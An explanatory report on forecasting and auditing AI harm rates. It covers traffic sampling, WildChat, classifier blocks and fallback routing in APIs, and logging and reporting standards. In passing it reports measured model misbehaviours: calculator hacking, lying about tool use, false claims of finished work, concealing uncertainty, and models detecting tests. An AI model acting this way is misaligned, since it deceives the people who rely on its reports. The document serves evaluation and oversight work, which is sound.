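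OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra in September, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But in 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which isn't a clean baseline because it came from several models. Astra still had fewer flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced such a suspicion. This makes it less likely that the suspicion explains the result, though a model can suspect a test without writing so.

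### Conversations that the sample leaves out

A random sample represents only the traffic it is drawn from. For the main study, Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, along with Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also left out all conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process.

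Some of these exclusions protect privacy, and the team says that its rates describe the filtered traffic. But the missing conversations probably differ from those in the sample. People may choose a Temporary Chat for questions they don't want stored. API customers write their own system prompts, which can change a model's harm rate considerably. Attached files can carry hidden instructions, so excluding conversations with attachments leaves out one route for indirect injection.

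Comparing the forecast with rates measured after release can't show how these omissions affect the estimate, because the measured rates exclude the same people. Suppose the included traffic has a harm rate of 10 per 100,000, and the excluded traffic, 40% of the total, has a rate of 30. A forecast of 10 would match the measured rate exactly, but the rate across all traffic would be 18.

Samples also miss very rare harms because they contain too few messages. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million answers has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would occur about 100 times in a product that gives a billion answers.

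Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. If 1% of traffic is risky and a tester finds 50 failures in 100,000 answers from those conversations, they contribute 0.5 failures per 100,000 answers overall. The same number of answers from ordinary traffic would probably have contained no failures. Unlike the Challenging Prompts, such a sample can yield a realistic rate, because the tester knows what share of traffic each part represents.

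### Blocked and rerouted messages

Williams and colleagues draw their sample from "eligible" user messages and list the exclusions above, but they don't say whether it includes messages that a filter blocked or a router sent to another model.

The omission could matter a lot for rare harms. Suppose an input classifier blocks 100 of 100,000 messages. Without the classifier, the new model would give harmful answers to 15 of the blocked messages and 10 of the rest. Users of the deployed system would receive only the 10.

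If the simulation includes the blocked messages and runs the model alone, it forecasts 25 per 100,000, which is 2.5 times the deployed system's rate. In the comparison between the two simulations, the excess would appear as an effect of the environment. The forecast is 10 if the simulation includes the blocked messages and keeps the filter on, and about 10 if the sample leaves those messages out.

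The last two forecasts differ once the filter changes. Suppose an update lets through half of the blocked messages, and that half is as dangerous as the rest. Users would then receive 17 or 18 harmful answers per 100,000. A developer that had kept the blocked messages could forecast the rise by rerunning them with the new filter, while one that had left them out would still forecast 10.

Rerouting makes it unclear which model's sample a message belongs to. The study's GPT-5 Thinking sample runs from August to November 2025, and ChatGPT began routing some distressed users to a reasoning model in September. If OpenAI sorted messages by the model that answered, the routing would have added distressed users to that sample partway through, and the rate of bad answers about mental health could have risen even if the model hadn't changed. If OpenAI sorted them by the model the user selected, some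 of the answers in the sample may have come from a different model.

Other OpenAI documents do state their configuration, but the configurations differ. In the system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, OpenAI forecasts rates for the model alone and says it expects lower rates in production, where other safeguards also operate. Such a forecast would be higher than the rate in real use even if the simulation worked perfectly. The test on public conversations that OpenAI published alongside the June study used the full set of safeguards.

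### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can download WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. According to Ai2, the research institute that publishes it, the project ran two public chatbots from April 2023 to April 2024, one on GPT-3.5 Turbo and one on GPT-4. Both used OpenAI's API. People could use the chatbots for free and without an account if they agreed to let the project collect and publish their conversations.

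The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they attracted mainly developers and others in the IT sector. The collection excludes people who refused to have their conversations published and anyone who started using chatbots after April 2024. It probably also includes few people who already paid for ChatGPT, since free access to GPT-4 would have appealed less to them.

It is less clear whether WildChat has too many sensitive conversations or too few. Ai2 warns that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration, and *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, raises the same concern about sensitive or forbidden tasks. But people with a private problem may not want to donate the conversation to a public dataset, so WildChat could have too many conversations about some sensitive subjects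 and too few about others.

Moderation can change the collection even more. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the publishers of WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, removed 1.54 million toxic conversations and left 3.20 million. Nearly a third of the original was therefore toxic. If a model gave a harmful answer in 1% of the toxic conversations and 0.01% of the others, its harm rate would be about 0.33% on the full collection and 0.01% on the cleaned one. This filter acts on the test set instead of the product, but it can lower the measured rate just as much.

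The larger release also contains a lot of repetition. The same study removed about three quarters of the English conversations left after its earlier steps because their wording was frequently repeated. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity. A random sample of the whole release could consist largely of a few prompts sent thousands of times, and if a model failed on one of them, the repeated failure could dominate the harm rate.

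### The test against real rates

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested the original million-conversation collection. They sampled about 100,000 conversations at random, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in each, and graded the rewritten answers for 19 behaviours. They then compared the rates of these behaviours with those in real ChatGPT use. They don't say whether toxic conversations had been removed from the version they sampled.

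The forecasts were rough but informative. For 95% of them, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast would be between about 1 and about 110. The average error was much smaller. Williams and colleagues put it at a factor of 2.44 in the main study's version of the test, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic.

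A factor of 11 is too wide for deciding whether a particular harm is acceptably rare, but estimates this rough can still separate behaviours that occur once in 1,000 answers from those that occur once in 100,000. Comparing models is harder, because they often differ by less than a factor of two. Estimates from WildChat identified the better of two models for a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. An auditor could use these estimates to decide what to investigate, but they are too unreliable for ranking two similar models.

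Like the production rates, the WildChat rates came from models running behind OpenAI's full set of safeguards, so they describe the deployed system. An outside auditor who repeats the test through the API won't have the same safeguards and may get different rates. If the auditor's harm rate were twice the production rate, the auditor couldn't tell from the rate alone whether WildChat was a poor sample or ChatGPT's filters were stopping half the harm. Sheahan and Carroll's results therefore don't establish how accurate an outside auditor's forecasts would be.

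Auditors usually can't read the model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealing uncertainty.

The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected with agents and tools, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and false claims of finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure can't describe the typical error, because these six are among the eight behaviours with an average error of 3.6. It probably comes from a few extreme misses or a different way of averaging, but they don't explain which in the post.

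The WildChat sample triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in real use, even though few of its conversations would give a model reason to use a tool, let alone to misreport its output. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies through their APIs and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models had also appeared in an earlier audit with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, though replacing GPT-5.4 with o3, another OpenAI model, hardly changed the order. They had no production data from the other companies, so nobody has checked whether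 WildChat predicts harm rates for those companies' products. They don't say how the judge scored prompts that a company's own filter had blocked.

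## What to log and report so that the gap can be seen

For current Claude models, a tester can usually tell from the API's replies whether a filter intervened, as long as the test program stores more than the text of each answer.

### What Anthropic's API returns

Every completed reply has a field called `stop_reason`. The value "end_turn" means the model finished its answer, and "refusal" means a safety classifier stopped the request. A refusal also has a second field, `stop_details.category`, for the subject that triggered the classifier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber, bio, frontier_llm (help with developing competing models), reasoning_extraction (attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning) and general_harms. The category is empty if the refusal matches none of them.

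If the developer has turned on fallback, the reply also contains a block of type "fallback" wherever one model takes over from another. The block names both models and the category. The `usage.iterations` field lists each attempt with its model and token usage. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5 reads a prompt and writes nothing, then Opus 4.8 writes 264 tokens. Adding up these entries gives the fallback rate by request or by token.

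| What happened | `stop_reason` | Other signs in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The first model answered | Usually "end_turn" | No fallback entry in `usage.iterations` |
| The first model itself declined | Usually "end_turn" | Ordinary text, which a grader has to recognise as a refusal |
| A classifier blocked the prompt, with no fallback | "refusal" | A category, if one applies |
| The second model answered after a block | Usually "end_turn" | A fallback marker, and entries for both models |
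| A later turn went straight to the second model | Usually "end_turn" | No marker, and an entry for the second model only |
| Classifiers blocked the prompt on every model | "refusal" | Entries for every model tried |

The fifth row is easy to get wrong. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later turns directly to the second model, and these turns carry no marker because no model declined them. If a filter flags the third turn of a ten-turn conversation and the second model answers the rest, the transcript has one marker but eight answers from the second model. Only `usage.iterations` and the field naming the answering model show all eight.

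This memory could also affect repeated tests. The API recognises a conversation by a hash (a short code computed from its earlier content), and the memory applies across a whole organisation. A tester who replays the same scripted conversation within the hour may therefore get the second model even if the replay isn't flagged, so runs that look independent may not be.

Streaming, in which the API sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, could also hide a switch between models. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide that Anthropic published on launch day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that if a classifier blocked a prompt before any output, the stream began with the second model's answer and sent no fallback event. A tester who counted fallback events in June would have missed all of these switches. Anthropic has since changed this, and such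 a stream now opens with the marker. The guide also warns that statistics recorded under the requested model "will be wrong whenever a fallback is used".

The guide also says the model's own refusals return the stop reason "refusal", but Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* now says they arrive as ordinary text. If the guide was right at the time, a June refusal with no category could have come from either the model or a classifier.

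Streaming can change the answer. When a classifier interrupts a streamed answer partway, the second model continues from the text already written. Without streaming, the API discards that text and the second model starts from the beginning. Even with identical prompts and filters, a grader may therefore judge text written by two models in a streamed test but by only one in a non-streamed test.

### What a simple log gets wrong

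A tester who monitors only errors will miss Anthropic's blocks, because the API returns them as successful replies. A blocked request in a batch has the status "succeeded". OpenAI's API returns an error for a flagged cybersecurity request, so a comparison of error rates would count these blocks but none of Anthropic's.

Counting every empty answer as a refusal, as Zhang and colleagues did, can also overcount refusals. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes returns an empty answer with the stop reason "end_turn", typically after using a tool, because it treats its turn as complete. Anthropic also warns that the wording of its explanations changes, so searching for a fixed refusal message won't work either.

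Server load can change whether a prompt is counted as a fallback or a refusal. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, with a suggested model for the retry in a separate field. On a busy day, the fallback rate would fall and the refusal rate would rise even if the filters had not changed.

None of the documented fields gives the classifier's version, and updates don't reach every service at once. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company updated its biology classifier on its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow. Two people testing Fable 5 on 7 August could have encountered different filters, so a log needs to include the service as well as the date. The same page explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search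 results and stored memories, so a log of only the typed prompt may omit the text that caused the block.

Inspect, UK AISI's framework, already records which model was requested and which one answered, and it counts turns that went straight to the fallback model. According to its documentation, the API doesn't report a refusal's category once a fallback has answered. Anthropic's current response format does include the category, so testers who need it should check the raw reply.

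### A minimum record for each request

A company that runs its own system can record more than an API customer sees. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that makes up to four decisions about a request: whether to admit it, how to handle it, whether retrieved documents can support an answer, and whether to release the answer. A "Decision Trace" stores each decision with the stage responsible, the rule or threshold applied, the evidence consulted, the outcome and the time. In one example, a rule called "block_instruction_override" stops a request for bomb-making instructions. In another, a question about the capital of France passes in 917 milliseconds. Evaluators need records of the requests that pass as well as those that are blocked to calculate the share blocked.

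Such a trace records what the system did, but a safety test also needs a record of the prompts and the grading. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to specify the model or system they tested and its settings. The record below draws on these precedents and on the failures described in earlier sections. Items marked "Proposed" are synthesized from those cases and are not part of an existing log or standard.

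| Item | Error it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt identifier and version of the prompt set | Mistaking a change of prompts for a change in the model | Proposed |
| Requested model and answering model | Crediting the first model with the second model's answers | UK AISI |
| Service, system prompt, fallback setting, streaming and account type | Applying the rate to the wrong configuration | Settings from ISED, this list proposed |
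| Each filter's decision, including passes | Losing the denominator | Zhou and colleagues |
| Each filter's version and the text it received | Testing a filter on text it would never see in use | Proposed |
| Who refused: a filter, the model or neither | Counting blocks as caution by the model | Proposed |
| Grader's version, with separate labels for harm, refusal and "not graded" | Treating every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful | Proposed |
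| Errors and number of attempts | Counting a busy server as a refusal | Proposed |
| Date and time | Comparing results from before and after an update | Zhou and colleagues |

An outside tester can't fill in every row. If a company doesn't disclose its filter's version, the tester should enter "unknown" rather than leave the item out, so that readers know the version is missing.

### A minimum report

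Few readers will examine the records themselves, so the published report needs the count at every stage. For the thousand-prompt example, with blocking, the counts are:

| Stage | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 |
| Lost to errors after retries | 0 |
| Blocked by the input classifier | 700 |
| Sent to a second model | 0 |
| Reached the first model | 300 |
| Declined by the first model | 270 |
| Answered but not graded | 0 |
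| Harmful answers delivered | 30 |

A reader can use these numbers to calculate the deployed harm rate, the first model's harm rate on the prompts that reached it, the refusal rate, and the filter's share of refusals.

The report should also state the harm rate of the model alone, or a range if nobody could measure it, and the over-refusal rate of the same configuration on harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues come close to this. On 400 HarmBench prompts, their full system gave unsafe responses to one (0.25%), while the model alone gave them to 63 (15.75%). In a separate test of 200 harmless prompts, the full system let 89.5% through, compared with 98.5% for the model alone. Readers can use these figures to weigh the reduction in unsafe responses against the increase in over-refusal.

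The tester should also report the rule for missing results, that is, whether errors, blocks and ungraded answers counted as safe, as harmful or not at all. The report should include the lowest and highest rates that other choices would produce, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did for their grader's refusals. For tests with a fallback, the tester should specify whether the score is blended, strict or separated. The report should also include the test dates and how the tester chose the prompts. The stage counts, the paired rates and the rule for missing results are proposals.

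*RADE* (2026), a framework for systems that route and escalate requests, recommends that when a model keeps learning after release, researchers report both its gains on new data and the behaviour it has retained from earlier versions. The same practice would suit a retrained filter. Rerunning the old prompt set through the new filter would show whether a drop in false alarms came with more missed attacks.

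### Estimating what the filter hid

The thousand-prompt example assumed that the tester could send all 700 blocked prompts to the model with the filter off. Outsiders usually can't. They know that the model gave 30 harmful answers to the prompts that reached it, but not what it would have done with the rest. If *x* is the number of blocked prompts that would have led to harmful answers, then:

harm rate of the model alone = (30 + *x*) / 1,000

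Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 700, the rate lies between 3% and 73%. In the general formula, the lower limit is *p* × *h* and the upper limit is *p* × *h* + *b*, where *b* is the blocked share. Any prompts that went to a second model would widen the range in the same way, because the first model didn't answer them either.

A tester could narrow this range by assuming that the model is no more likely to answer a blocked prompt than one that got through. Both the rate on blocked prompts and the rate for the model alone would then be at most 10%. Karne's experiment supports that assumption for four guardrails in front of one model. The assumption would fail for a filter built specifically to catch what the model misses, so the tester has to state it.

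An audit sample doesn't require that assumption. The developer, or an auditor with the right access, picks 100 of the 700 blocked prompts at random and sends them to the model with the filter off. Suppose 6 get harmful answers. Applying that 6% to all 700 gives 42, so the estimate for the model alone is (30 + 42) / 1,000, or 7.2%. The true figure in the example is 7%.

The estimate is close partly by luck. A different random 100 might have contained 3 harmful answers or 10. With 6 out of 100, the 95% interval is about 3% to 12% for the blocked prompts and about 5% to 12% for the model alone, which is still far narrower than 3% to 73%. Auditing 400 blocked prompts would reduce the margin to about one percentage point either way. If the first 100 had produced no harmful answers, the rate could still be as high as about 3% among the blocked prompts and about 5% for the model alone.

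NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *New Report* that common ways of reporting benchmarks may conflate different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. Both can happen here. The interval above applies only to these 1,000 prompts. Estimating the rate on similar prompts in general means treating the 1,000 as a sample too, which raises the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points. Neither standard error accounts for mistakes by the grader.

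The audited prompts have to be a random sample of the 700. If engineers instead checked 100 borderline prompts, where the filter was least certain, and 20 got harmful answers, applying that rate to all 700 would give 17% for the model alone, more than twice the true figure. Auditors can sample borderline prompts more heavily if they weight each group's rate by its share of the 700.

Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. Suppose a screening test flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and biopsies find disease in 80 of those 100. Doctors seldom order a biopsy after a negative result, so only 90 of the other 900 patients have one, and 2 of those 90 have the disease. If we count only the patients who had biopsies, the test seems to have found 80 of 82 cases, or 98%. But if the 90 were chosen at random from the 900, about 20 of the 900 have the disease, and the test found 80 of about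 100 cases, or 80%.

In both medicine and AI filtering, the test being evaluated also determines which cases have a known true result. The missing results are mostly for unflagged patients in medicine and for flagged prompts in a filtered system. In both fields, the remedy is to check a random sample of the missing group and scale the results up to the whole group.

Auditing blocked prompts from real users takes more care, because users should not receive harmful answers for the sake of a measurement. The system can block the prompt as usual and show the user only the refusal, while a separate copy of the model answers the prompt and a grader labels the answer.

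### Why a better filter score may not mean a safer system

Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that a better safeguard score does not establish that the deployed system is safer, which suggests that reporting a filter's improved accuracy is no substitute for this work. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues make a related argument about model scores in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026).

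Zhou and colleagues ran their system on 200 harmful requests, first normally and then with the input filter's decisions recorded but not enforced. The share of requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. The filter made the same checks both times, so an evaluator who tested only the filter would have seen the same score and missed the drop.

A filter can also be redundant on a particular test. When the team removed the output check, the rate of unsafe responses to the HarmBench prompts stayed at 0.25%. A more accurate output check could hardly have lowered that rate, although it might help with harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, and HarmBench contains few of those requests. A developer who wants to claim that a new filter makes users safer therefore has to run the whole system on the same prompts twice, once with the old filter and once with the new one.

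### What existing standards ask for

In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance and observed that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Several organisations have since published advice, but little of it deals directly with filters. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document available from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes both safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusals, and the interpretation of results, so it gives testers no guidance on how to count a block.

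Other standards cover some of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with 23 experts, calls for developers to disclose what their chemical and biological tests measure, how they ran them and how the results affected decisions. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to provide a checklist for reporting an evaluation's context, and suggests that developers can add this information to their existing system cards. The stage counts proposed above would also fit there, in a table of eight or nine rows.

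OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations says that a claim about safeguards should come with the safeguard configuration tested. Reporting that configuration would have shown whether GPT-6 Astra had its production safeguards when it scored 0% on exceeding its permitted target. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats the choice of system, attacks, grader, metric and reporting rules as together shaping the evidence, and it validates its automated grader against human labels. UK AISI adds that evaluators should consider different languages, because safeguards may work better in some than in others. A filter trained mainly on English could block far fewer harmful prompts in Swahili, and a single count across languages would hide the difference.

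The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), has more official weight. In its safety chapter, the signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing how well their safeguards work. One way to do that would be to repeat an audit sample after each filter update. But the chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, not to AI systems as such. Under the chapter, the surrounding system matters when a provider assesses a model's risks, but a company that puts its own guardrail in front of somebody else's model is not covered.

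According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, signatories must also describe how they intend a model to behave, including which topics it should refuse. Readers can compare that description with a refusal rate only if they know whether each refusal came from the model or a filter. If a filter blocks nearly every biology prompt, readers can learn almost nothing from a high refusal rate about whether the model follows its specification.

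### Privacy, cost and attackers

Privacy is a smaller obstacle in testing than in live use, because a test log contains the tester's own prompts. Records of real traffic may contain medical questions, confidential code or confessions, and blocked prompts are probably among the most sensitive. The public report consists of totals, so it doesn't need to include prompts. A developer can also limit what it stores. To route later turns, Anthropic keeps only a hash of the conversation and the name of the model that answered. An audit needs the full text, but the developer can run the audit immediately and keep only the labels. Even totals can expose someone if a category contains only two or three people, so developers should merge or withhold very small counts.

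Logging takes little extra work, since Anthropic's API already returns several of the items and the tester chooses many of the others. Audits take more work, and they also use some of the computing time that early blocking saves. Zhou and colleagues' system averaged 297 milliseconds per HarmBench prompt with its input filter on and 4,008 without it. Answering every blocked prompt would lose that saving, but an audit can keep most of it by answering only a small random sample. Staff to check the grader's labels and keep the dangerous answers secure will probably be the larger expense. ISED accepts that disclosure should be proportionate, and a small company using a standard guardrail for a recipe website could reasonably skip the audit and publish the range.

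The most serious objection is that a record listing the rule behind each block, such as "block_instruction_override", would help attackers write prompts that avoid that rule. Publishing only totals removes most of that risk. Attackers can already learn whether a prompt passes by sending it, and Anthropic's API tells them which category they triggered. Anthropic also charges for blocked prompts in three of its five categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

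Some totals would still be useful to an attacker, such as a table showing that a filter blocks 98% of plain requests but only 28% of disguised ones. In such cases, the developer could give the full breakdown to an outside auditor and publish only the combined rate until it has repaired the filter. But everyone else would then have to trust the auditor, whereas *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* calls for safety measurements to be open to falsification. As a reasonable compromise, the auditor could draw the random sample, rerun the blocked prompts and publish the counts with their margins of error, while keeping the prompts and the filter's rules private.
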